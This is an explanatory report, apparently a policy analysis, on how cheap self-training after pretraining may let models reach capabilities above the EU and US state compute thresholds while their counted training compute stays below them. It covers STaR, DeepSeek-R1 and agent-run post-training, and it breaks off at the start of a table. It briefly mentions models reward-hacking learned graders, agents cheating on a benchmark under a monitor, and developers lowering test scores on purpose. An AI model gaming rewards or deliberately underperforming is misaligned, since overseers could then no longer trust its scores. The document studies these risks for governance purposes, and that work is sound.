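# How cheap post-training self-improvement affects the compute thresholds used in AI governance

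## Compute thresholds and the assumption behind them

A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law regulates an AI model or the company that trained it. The European Union and three US states have written such thresholds into law. A developer adds up the arithmetic operations used to train a model, and if the total exceeds the threshold, the developer takes on duties such as testing the model for dangerous abilities, publishing safety documents or reporting accidents to a government office. Legislators chose computation because developers can count it and because, for more than a decade, models trained with more computation were generally more capable.

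Developers can also improve a model after its main training run, partly by training it on data it generates itself, and this can use a small fraction of the original computation. A model improved this way might match the abilities of models above the legal threshold while its own total computation stays below it. Whether this happens often enough to matter depends on how much computation each stage of training uses and how much it improves the model's abilities.

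### Counting the arithmetic

Training compute is the total number of operations performed during training, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as an addition or multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers store fractions and very large values. FLOP/s means operations per second and measures a chip's speed. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, compares training compute to the distance a car has travelled, so FLOP/s corresponds to the car's speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) uses the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that performs up to 312 trillion operations a second. At that rate, one A100 performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. A developer would need about 53,000 of them running at full speed for a week to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

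A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to predict what comes next in a text. It processes the text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. During pretraining, usually the largest stage, the model processes trillions of tokens, and the training program adjusts the parameters after each batch to improve the predictions. Post-training is all the training that follows. It includes fine-tuning, which continues the process on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. When the model itself produces the examples, answers or tasks, the process is called self-training.

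Inference is the use of a trained model without changing its parameters. A single answer takes very little compute compared with a training run, but for a service with hundreds of millions of users, all the answers together can take several orders of magnitude more compute than training did. None of the thresholds below includes the compute a company uses to answer its users.

For language models there is a standard shortcut for estimating training compute:

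training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations (FLOP) that training requires per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, which is 2 FLOP. Working backwards through the network to calculate how much each parameter contributed to the error takes about twice as much arithmetic, which adds another 4 FLOP. Many recent models send each token through only part of the network, and for these only the parameters in that part, called active parameters, count.

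Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes an estimated 6 × 10^11 × 2 × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is a fifth above the EU's threshold and about an eighth of the threshold that the US states use. Inference needs only the forward pass, so the same model uses about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token it generates and 2 × 10^14 for a thousand-token answer, or about one sixty-billionth of its training compute.

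Post-training has traditionally added little to a model's total training compute. In 2024, Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of pretraining compute in the usual case. The highest figure they knew of was about 14%, apart from a small robotics model whose fine-tuning used roughly twice its pretraining compute. They recommended that regulators count only pretraining compute, partly because post-training added so little. They also accepted that post-training can significantly improve a model's abilities, which makes it difficult for thresholds to track those abilities when the added compute is so small.

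### Why legislators chose compute

The idea that capability tracks compute comes from research on scaling laws for language models. Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, trained models of different sizes and compared their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Loss fell smoothly as compute rose. In its simplest form the curve is L = a × C^(−b), where L is the loss, C is the training compute, and a and b are fitted constants, so every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by the same proportion. Models with lower loss also tended to do better on practical tests, though the improvement was less smooth. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* reports that early models in the development of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a test of simple arithmetic, and that performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Between 2010 and May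 2024, developers raised the compute behind notable models four- to fivefold a year, and the models got better. Most of the legal thinking about thresholds took shape during this period.

A scaling law describes the effect of varying the amount of training compute while the training method stays fixed, so it doesn't show what happens when a developer changes the method and uses the same amount of compute. Heim and Koessler, who wrote the fullest defence of compute as a regulatory measure, acknowledged that it is linked to risk through a series of correlations. Compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. Since none of these correlations is perfect, they called compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

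Much of their case for using compute anyway is about timing. A regulator who wants precautions during training, such as protecting the model against theft, needs to know which models to worry about before anyone can test them. Developers can estimate compute before training from the model's design and the amount of data, and they do so in any case because large runs tie up thousands of chips and a great deal of money. Test scores are available much later, and user numbers later still. The EU's legislators gave the same reason for using compute in the preamble to the AI Act. *Recital 112*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, notes that training takes considerable planning and that providers allocate compute up front.

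Compute is also a single number that people outside the developer can check. Firms that rent out chips know how much their customers use and can confirm a total without seeing the model's design or data. A benchmark score is easier to manipulate, since a developer may be able to lower it on purpose without making the model much less capable.

Thresholds of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP also exempt universities and start-ups almost automatically because of the cost of training at that scale. At the 2024 rental prices that Heim and Koessler assumed, a final pretraining run cost about $7 million at 10^25 FLOP and about $70 million at 10^26, excluding staff and experiments. The exemption weakens as chips improve. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the compute a dollar buys on machine-learning processors doubles every 2.1 years.

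They concluded that a compute threshold should work as a first filter to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. Evaluations of the model and assessments of its risks should then determine what the developer has to do. They compared this arrangement with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires an online platform to assess its systemic risks once it has 45 million monthly users in the Union, even though the number of users doesn't measure whether the platform does any harm. They argued that cruder measures should trigger cheaper and more provisional duties.

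The defence of compute thresholds as a filter works much better for harmless models that cross the threshold than for dangerous models that stay below it. If a harmless model crosses, the evaluations that follow will show that it is harmless, and the developer loses some time and money. But nobody is required to evaluate a dangerous model below the threshold, so the error can go unnoticed. Capability gains that require little compute produce this second kind of error.

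Heim and Koessler also listed resistance to evasion among the merits of compute, because a developer "cannot simply decide to use less compute" and keep the same capabilities if the architecture and training algorithm stay the same. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given capability, but they classed this as natural progress, not circumvention. The distinction helps in judging a company's motives but is little help to a regulator, because a capable model trained with less compute than the threshold is outside the law's reach whether or not its developer planned it that way.

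They also foresaw something close to the present problem. They wrote that pretraining might become less important in determining a model's final capabilities, which would make compute a worse proxy or no proxy at all, but they expected any such shift to be gradual. Sara Hooker, a critic of thresholds whom they were answering, had argued the same year that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Part of the disagreement is about how quickly thresholds would become obsolete, which evidence can settle.

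### The lines in the law

The United States set the first compute threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued on October 30, 2023. The order required companies to notify the federal government when they developed models using more than 10^26 operations, to report how they protected the model's parameters, and to share the results of red-teaming, which means deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. President Trump revoked the order on entering office, but the 10^26 figure remains in state law. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all enacted laws on frontier AI, and all three define a frontier model by that figure.

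The table follows the legal texts: for the EU, the European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52*; for California, AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the text in a database of AI legislation; for New York, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*; and for Illinois, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed.

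| Law | Line | Status in December 2026 | What crossing the line triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; model evaluation; assessment and mitigation of systemic risks; incident reports; cybersecurity |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force since January 1, 2026 | A transparency report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days. Above $500 million in revenue, also a public safety framework and summaries of risk assessments |
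| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. Above $500 million, also a disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs |
| Illinois, Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect January 1, 2027; framework and audit duties from 2028 | As in New York. Above $500 million, also a yearly independent audit |

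The EU's AI Act places heavier duties on general-purpose models with "high impact capabilities", and it presumes that a model has these once its cumulative training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or of learning that the model will cross it. With the notice, the provider may argue that the model, exceptionally, presents no systemic risk, which is roughly a risk of harm on the scale of the whole Union market or of society at large. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as presenting systemic risk if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

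Once the classification stands, the provider must meet the duties in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*. It must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, and assess and reduce the systemic risks it finds. It must also report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office and protect the model and the machines it runs on from attack. These duties became enforceable on August 2, 2026. The Commission can restrict a model's access to the European market and fine its provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026) in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24.

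The American laws are near copies of one another. Each defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who trains a frontier model is a frontier developer and must publish a transparency report when releasing it. Under California's law, the report includes the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them.

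The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The statutes define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. A model could do this, for example, by helping someone make a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Large developers must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

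Illinois goes furthest by requiring an outside audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a law firm's summary of the signed Act, confirms that the final law kept the compute and revenue thresholds. In New York and in the Illinois bill, the civil penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones apply only to large developers, so a small company above the 10^26 compute threshold has duties but faces much less risk if it ignores them.

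These state definitions leave less room for judgment than the EU's. A model at 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is, and the laws give officials no power to designate it as one. Nor can a developer above the threshold escape the definition by showing that its model is harmless. According to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, another law firm's briefing, "only a handful" of models are above 10^26 operations so far.

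### The argument against a fixed line

The worry about cheap self-improvement can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The law uses training compute as a stand-in for capability.
2. Self-training raises capability for little additional compute.
3. Such gains continue, at a rate that forecasters can estimate in advance.
4. Legislators and regulators adjust the law more slowly than the gains build up.

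It follows that a fixed line comes to miss models that its authors meant it to catch.

A little algebra shows what the premises have to deliver. Let T be the legal line and C the compute that a developer spends on pretraining. Let s be the extra compute for self-training, as a share of C, and let g be the factor by which the developer would have had to multiply C to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. The total that counts in law is C × (1 + s), while the model performs like one trained with g × C. It slips under the line when

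C × (1 + s) ≤ T < g × C

Suppose, for illustration, that s is 1% and g is 3. A model with 30 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens takes 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP to pretrain. Self-training brings the total to about 3.64 × 10^24 FLOP, far below the EU's threshold, but the model performs like one trained with 1.08 × 10^25 FLOP, just above it. With these values, every model pretrained with between about 3.3 × 10^24 and 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP stays below the threshold while performing like a model above it. Counting the self-training compute, as the laws do, barely narrows this range because s is so small.

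The example overstates the problem in one respect. Developers were already post-training their models when legislators chose these numbers, so the 10^25 FLOP threshold reflected the abilities of models with some post-training from the start. Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to account for such improvements indirectly, when deciding where to set the threshold. The threshold therefore weakens as g grows beyond its level when the law was written. If g doubles, a developer can use 5 × 10^24 FLOP to reach abilities that used to require 10^25. A legislature can correct for one doubling by changing the threshold once. The argument therefore depends on continuing gains, which makes the third premise more important than it first seems.

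The fourth premise depends partly on legal procedure. The Commission can amend its threshold without a new act of parliament. California's Department of Technology must review the state's definitions every year, but it can only recommend changes to the Legislature.

Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion applies only to models that start somewhat below a threshold, namely those from smaller or later developers and the smaller models from large laboratories. All of these laws still cover a company whose pretraining run alone exceeds 10^26 FLOP, whatever it does afterwards.

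It is not obvious whether legislators meant to cover those models. The EU's text targets capability and treats compute as evidence of it, so the threshold fails in its purpose if a highly capable model falls below 10^25 FLOP, unless the Commission designates that model. In the findings that open SB 53, California's Legislature gave two aims, to track "the very most advanced" systems and to spare smaller companies behind the frontier. A compute threshold tracks both cost and capability, so it serves both aims only while capability stays expensive. The Legislature seems to have anticipated this. It wrote in the same findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

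## How models are trained on their own output, and what it costs

Self-training works because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. A short program can compare the last line of a mathematics solution with an answer key, or run code against a set of tests. A model that solves a problem one time in ten will usually find a correct solution in thirty attempts, and training on that solution makes similar ones more likely, without anyone having to write a solution by hand. The added compute goes into generating the attempts and training on them, so the amount depends largely on how many tokens the developer generates.

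### Keeping the answers that check out

The simplest version of the idea is *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, by Eric Zelikman and colleagues. They started with a large set of questions that had known answers but no worked solutions. One round of the method has four steps:

1. The model sees a few worked examples and writes out its reasoning and a final answer for every question.
2. A program discards each attempt whose final answer is wrong.
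3. For the questions it failed, the model gets the correct answer as a hint and writes reasoning that leads to it.
4. The researchers fine-tune the model on all the reasoning that reached a correct answer, and start the next round.

Without the third step, the model would train only on questions it can already solve. The method improved results on symbolic problems such as arithmetic and on reasoning in ordinary language, but it needs a model that already does better than chance. It didn't work on GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, even for arithmetic. Yes-or-no questions are also a problem, because bad reasoning leads to the right answer about half the time and the filter checks only the answer.

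In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers introduced reinforced self-training (ReST), which replaced the right-or-wrong filter with a score. The model generates a large batch of outputs, and the developer fine-tunes it on those that score above a cutoff, raising the cutoff with each pass. According to *AdaSTaR* (2025), many later variants drop the hints and instead draw several attempts at each question. Some restart from the original base model in every round, as STaR did, while others continue from the latest version.

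*EpiCaR* (2026) still uses the basic loop, STaR, as its main baseline. It points out that training for accuracy alone often makes a model's confidence a worse guide to whether it is right.

### Reinforcement learning with automatic checks

Filtering discards a model's wrong attempts, while reinforcement learning also trains on them, making them less likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes this process in unusual detail. The company started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pretrained model not yet trained to follow instructions, and trained it on mathematics, coding and logic questions whose answers a program could check.

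For each question, the model writes 16 answers. A program gives each answer a reward r for being correct and for putting the reasoning between the required markers. The training algorithm then compares each answer with the others in its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation

The algorithm makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It limits how much one update can change the model and penalises drift from an earlier copy of it.

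Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct, and the reward depends only on correctness, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero. The developer has then spent compute on 16 answers that provide no training signal, which is why much of the later work tries to find questions of intermediate difficulty.

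DeepSeek did not use a second neural network to grade the reasoning tasks because, in large runs, the model being trained tends to find answers that such a grader wrongly scores highly, a problem known as reward hacking. Retraining the grader also takes more compute.

The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, was trained for 10,400 steps with 512 answers per step, or about 5.3 million answers in total. Its average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and this stage used no human-written solutions. Its answers also became much longer during training, so it uses more inference compute per question than the model it came from.

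R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. To make the released model, R1, DeepSeek first fine-tuned the base model on a few thousand conversational examples and repeated the reinforcement learning. It then sampled many answers from the resulting model and kept the correct ones, much as in STaR, to get about 600,000 reasoning examples. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the whole set. It finished with another round of reinforcement learning.

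The *Nature* version of the paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), shows how much each stage contributed. The final R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME, barely above R1-Zero. On AlpacaEval, which estimates how often a model's answers beat another model's, R1-Zero scored 24.7% and R1 scored 87.6%. Self-training on automatically checked answers had produced nearly all of the improvement in mathematics, but improving general usefulness required other data and, in the last stage, graders trained to predict which answers people prefer.

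### What DeepSeek-R1 cost

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on 512 of Nvidia's H800 chips for about 198 hours, and R1 on the same chips for about 80 hours. Creating the fine-tuning data took another 5,000 chip-hours. The total was 147,000 chip-hours, which DeepSeek priced at $294,000 by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour. The figure excludes staff, the trial runs on a smaller model, and the base model, which cost about $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

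*What went into training DeepSeek R1*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, puts the base model's pretraining at 2.66 million chip-hours and 3 × 10^24 FLOP. By that chip-hour figure, post-training took about 5.5% as much chip time as pretraining.

The legal thresholds are set in operations, and by that measure the share was probably much smaller. Epoch AI estimated that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about a fifth of pretraining. DeepSeek hadn't yet disclosed how many answers it generated per step, so Epoch AI used the settings from DeepSeek's earlier work, which implied 65,536. Epoch AI flagged this as its largest uncertainty, and the actual number turned out to be 512.

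Redoing the estimate with the disclosed settings gives about 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP, or 0.2% of pretraining compute, if answers averaged 4,000 tokens, the length Epoch AI read off DeepSeek's charts. At that length, the 5.3 million answers contain 2.1 × 10^10 tokens. The base model has 37 billion active parameters, and each token takes about 2 FLOP per active parameter to generate and about 6 to train on. DeepSeek capped answers at 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and at 65,536 afterwards. Even if every answer had reached its cap, the same formula would give about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2% of pretraining compute, although it omits the extra operations per token that very long answers require.

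R1-Zero nevertheless took 3.8% as much chip time as pretraining, probably because chips generate text inefficiently. A model produces each answer one token at a time, and much of a chip's arithmetic capacity sits idle while the chip fetches parameters from memory. A company pays for the idle time, but a threshold in FLOP doesn't count it. Self-training can therefore look considerably larger in budgets and chip-hours than it is in the legal total.

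### Models that write their own exercises

DeepSeek's method still needs questions with known answers. R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps of 32 questions each, or 1.6 passes through the training set, which implies a set of roughly 208,000 questions. In several newer methods, the model also writes the questions.

In *Absolute Zero* (2025), a single model both proposes and solves programming tasks. To make a task, it looks at a few earlier ones and writes a new program and an input for it. A Python interpreter runs the program and records the output, rejecting any program that crashes, is unsafe or doesn't give the same output every time. The model can then practise predicting the output from the program and the input, finding an input that gives a known output, or reconstructing a program from several inputs and outputs. Since the interpreter supplies the correct answers, the model's mistakes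 about what a program does can't enter the answer key.

R-Zero, from the same year, has no such outside check. One copy of a model, the challenger, writes questions and another copy, the solver, answers them. R-Zero treats the solver's most common answer as correct, so if the solver consistently makes the same error, that error enters the training data. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) keeps this loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples. It also estimates how often the solver succeeds at each task and trains only on tasks of medium difficulty, where the advantages aren't close to zero.

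Three papers from 2026 extend the approach to other kinds of work. *Dr. Zero* trains models to answer questions by searching for information. A proposer writes questions that take different numbers of search steps, and a solver from the same base model tries to answer them. The proposer's reward for easy questions falls as the solver improves, so the questions get harder. The search engine ties the training to outside facts, as the interpreter does in *Absolute Zero*. *G-Zero* applies self-play to open-ended text, which has no answer key, and *J-Zero* adds a judge to the challenger and solver. Each additional role requires more computation. A judge, for example, has to process every answer it grades.

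Another approach is to let the model decide how to turn a text into training data. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a system called SEAL writes "self-edits", which are training examples and sometimes settings for the training run. The developers fine-tune the model on a self-edit, test the result and use the score as a reward for writing better ones. They tried it on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, and hid the passage at test time so that the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and SEAL's own examples worked better than examples written by GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model. The method uses a lot of compute for what it produces, since every candidate self-edit needs its own small training run before it can be scored.

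### Agents that run the training

People design the training procedure in all of these methods, but an AI agent, a model that can write and run code over many steps, can also do that job. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a small pretrained model, a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, but no starter code or data. The agents could use any method except training on the test questions or substituting a different model. Another language model checked for cheating, and an agent caught cheating received the model's original score.

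The researchers used four base models of 1.7 to 4 billion parameters and seven benchmarks covering mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing correct commands for other software). In one run, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a 4-billion-parameter Google model at coding. Claude searched the web for a public dataset and wrote a filter to remove test questions. Its first training run timed out after almost six hours, so it cut the data by about 90% and tried again. The model's score rose from 0% to 37.3%, and using Claude itself cost $4.62.

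In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent was Claude Opus 4.6, with a weighted average of 23.2%. The base models averaged 7.5%, and the versions their developers had post-trained averaged 51.1%. Part of the agents' gain came from teaching the models to answer in the expected format. When Rank and colleagues showed the base models a few solved examples before each question, their average rose to 18.1%.

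Scores have risen since then. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports results for several of the same base models. The table lists some of its scores for Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, in percent, and the models that ran the agents.

| Who did the post-training | Weighted average | Function calling | School mathematics | Graduate-level science | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 4.9 | 0.4 |
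| Agent using GPT-5.5 | 27.5 | 46.0 | 64.0 | 33.2 | 8.0 |
| Agent using Kimi K3 | 30.3 | 0.0 | 76.4 | 16.1 | 28.5 |
| Agent using Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 27.7 | 37.2 |
| Agent using GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5 | 93.5 | 75.0 | 30.5 | 13.6 |
| Alibaba | 44.8 | 84.0 | 82.2 | 33.3 | 49.2 |

The agent using GPT-5.6 Sol closed about 79% of the gap between the base model and Alibaba's own version. In March, the best agent closed 36% of the corresponding gap, but that figure is an average over four base models, so the two aren't strictly comparable. Agents also have an easier task than the companies do, because each agent trains a separate copy of the model for each benchmark, while Alibaba's single model has to do well at everything.

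The training uses very little compute compared with pretraining. An H100 performs at most about 10^15 operations a second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so it can perform at most about 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP in ten hours. Pretraining a 4-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens takes over 6,000 times as much. The ten-hour figure excludes the compute used to run the agent, which is a much larger model.

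Other groups have given agents that automate post-training more structure or better tools. According to *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026), one system searches systematically through alternative datasets, and another divides the work into fixed stages for planning, data preparation, training and evaluation. RSI-Dojo generates large numbers of post-training tasks and uses records of agents' attempts at them to train a model that is better at post-training.

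### When a stronger model writes the examples

An agent in PostTrainBench may find that its best option is to use data from a stronger model. This is called distillation, and it affects thresholds differently from self-training. A developer can only distil an ability that another model already has, so distillation helps smaller models catch up but doesn't by itself produce abilities beyond those of the best existing model. In self-training, the model learns from its own attempts, so the result isn't limited by a teacher's ability.

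Two well-known results from early 2025 are easy to mistake for self-training. The first, *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025), fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 examples. This took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or at most about 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% when the researchers also made it reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever it would have stopped.

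The reasoning in those 1,000 examples came from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which scored 60% on the same test. The researchers had Gemini solve about 59,000 questions, removed badly formatted examples and questions that were easy for two Qwen models, and chose the final 1,000 to cover 50 subject areas. Training on 1,000 examples picked at random gave much worse results, and training on all 59,000 was not substantially better than training on the selected 1,000. Correct answers mattered less than this selection, since only 53.6% of Gemini's solutions in the final set were right. This suggests that the model mainly learned how to work through a problem at length.

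In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples, and it scored 57.1% on the AIME. An earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples scored 6.5%. The researchers relied less completely on stronger models, because they began with official solutions where these existed. But they used DeepSeek-R1 and other strong reasoning models to choose the 817 problems from a pool of tens of millions, looking for problems that these models often failed to solve. They argue that so few examples can be enough because the model has already acquired the knowledge in pretraining, which bears on whether post-training adds abilities or draws out existing ones.

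DeepSeek also distilled R1 into six smaller models, using the 800,000 examples from R1's training. The examples contained about 4.3 billion tokens, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them for two or three passes takes roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME, considerably better than s1, but it used 800 times as many examples and at least 70 times the training compute.

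### Few examples can still mean many tokens

Training the s1 student model took very little compute. In reinforcement learning, however, the number of examples is a poor guide to the amount of compute used, because the model can attempt the same question any number of times.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, on a single geometry problem. Its score on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, and its average over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.6% to 35.7%. Training on a set of 1,209 problems gave almost identical results, 73.6% and 35.9%. Many other single problems worked nearly as well. One of these asked for the wind speed that would put a given pressure on a sail, and the model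 could already do nearly all of it before this training.

Training on one problem didn't reduce the computation. To fill each training batch, the researchers copied the problem 128 times and had the model answer each copy 8 times, so every step used 1,024 answers, the same number as with the larger set. The model trained on the geometry problem reached its best MATH500 score after 1,940 steps, when it had answered the problem about two million times. The model trained on the larger set reached its best score after 1,160 steps. Training on one problem therefore used less than a thousandth as many problems but took about two-thirds more steps. Choosing the problem had also required a preliminary run of 500 steps on all 1,209 problems.

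If every answer reached the limit of 3,072 tokens, two million answers would contain about 6 × 10^9 tokens and require about 7 × 10^19 FLOP for a model of this size. This is very little compute in absolute terms, but only because the model is so small.

The large jump in the score also overstates how much mathematics the model learned. The untrained model often failed to give a final answer in a usable form, and Wang and colleagues found that fixing this accounted for much of the gain from some examples and a similarly large part of the gain from the full dataset. Training that rewarded only variety in the model's output, not correct answers, raised the MATH500 score by 27 points. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a Meta model that had already been post-trained, gained only 1.5 points on average from training on the sail problem.

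A follow-up, *One Sample to Rule Them All* (2026), found that training on one well-chosen mathematics problem also improves results in physics, chemistry and biology. An artificial problem that combined several disciplines did better than any single natural one. Using so few problems lowers the cost of collecting data, which can be high in fields where only experts can write good questions, but it doesn't change the cost of generating answers.

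### A worked example

Take the model from the earlier threshold calculation, with 100 billion active parameters and 20 trillion pretraining tokens, which needs 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP to pretrain. Its developer runs reinforcement learning on one million problems, with 16 attempts at each and an average of 4,000 tokens per attempt:

10^6 × 16 × 4,000 = 6.4 × 10^10 tokens

8 × 10^11 × 6.4 × 10^10 ≈ 5 × 10^22 FLOP

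The first factor in the second line is 8 FLOP for each of the 10^11 parameters. The result is about 0.4% of the pretraining compute. The number of parameters appears in both totals and cancels out, so the share depends only on the numbers of tokens:

s ≈ (8 × generated tokens) / (6 × pretraining tokens)

Here s is the extra compute for self-training as a share of pretraining compute, as in the argument against a fixed line. For s to reach 10%, the developer would have to generate 1.5 trillion tokens, about 23 times as many as in the example. Filtering and fine-tuning takes less compute than reinforcement learning, because the developer uses 2 FLOP per parameter to generate each token but uses another 6 to train only on the attempts it keeps. If a quarter of the attempts in the example pass the filter, s falls to about 0.2%.

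Several assumptions in the example are low. Attempts can be much longer than 4,000 tokens (DeepSeek's limit was 65,536), and long attempts take more operations per token because each new token is computed from more preceding text. Hard problems may need 64 or more attempts before one succeeds. If a second model of the same size grades the answers, it adds about 2 FLOP per parameter for every token it reads. The earlier copy of the model that DeepSeek's algorithm uses to limit drift adds the same amount. Tasks in which the model operates other software also add text to process.

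These factors multiply, so with 32,000 tokens per attempt and 64 attempts per problem, the run takes 32 times as much compute, or about 14% of pretraining, even without the extra operations for long texts. That happens to match the highest share that Heim and Koessler knew of for a language model in 2024. Eight such rounds, each with new problems, would take more compute than pretraining did. How much of this compute a developer would pay for depends on how the gains from reinforcement learning grow with compute.

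## Measuring post-training gains in units of training compute

The argument against a fixed threshold used a factor g, which researchers call the compute-equivalent gain. It is how many times more compute a developer would have needed to get the same improvement from a bigger training run. It converts a better test score into FLOP, the unit the laws use for their thresholds. The conversion requires knowing how scores rise with compute, and for most tests the published data on that are thin.

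### Turning test scores into compute

Let P(C) be the score a model reaches on some test when its developer trains it with compute C and doesn't use the enhancement in question. With the enhancement, a model trained with the same C scores P*. Let C* be the compute at which a model without the enhancement would also score P*, so that P(C*) = P*. The gain is

g = C* / C

The definition assumes that developers balance model size and data well at both amounts of compute. If the larger model in the comparison is badly trained, C* comes out too high and the enhancement looks better than it is.

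Suppose that every tenfold increase in compute adds 10 points to the score, and that an enhancement adds 7. On a logarithmic scale, a bigger training run would need seven-tenths of a tenfold step to add those 7 points:

g = 10^(7/10) ≈ 5

The estimate depends heavily on the slope. If a tenfold increase in training compute adds 8 points, the same enhancement is worth 7.5 times the compute, but only 3.8 times if the increase adds 12 points.

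Researchers often have too few models to fit a slope, but they can still find a lower bound on the gain. If a small model with the enhancement beats an unenhanced model from the same family trained with 20 times the compute, the gain is more than 20-fold.

The gain can also vary with model size. For example, asking for step-by-step reasoning usually helps large models more than small ones. The gain that matters for a legal threshold is for models trained with somewhat less compute than the threshold, but most published estimates come from much smaller models.

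### Fourteen enhancements, converted

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, defined the compute-equivalent gain and applied it to fourteen examples from the research literature. They sorted the enhancements into five types:

- Tool enhancements teach a model to use software such as a search engine.
- Prompting enhancements change the text that the user gives the model.
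- Scaffolding is a program around the model that splits up a task and passes text between copies of the model.
- Solution choice means generating many answers and picking one.
- Data enhancements provide more or better examples for fine-tuning, including examples that a model wrote itself.

In most cases they searched published results for a small enhanced model that beat a larger plain one, and took the ratio of the two models' training compute. They ran no experiments of their own. The table gives seven of their estimates, with model sizes in parameters. GPT-3 and PaLM were early large language models from OpenAI and Google.

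| Type | Enhancement | Comparison | Gain | Extra training, as share of pretraining | Inference cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
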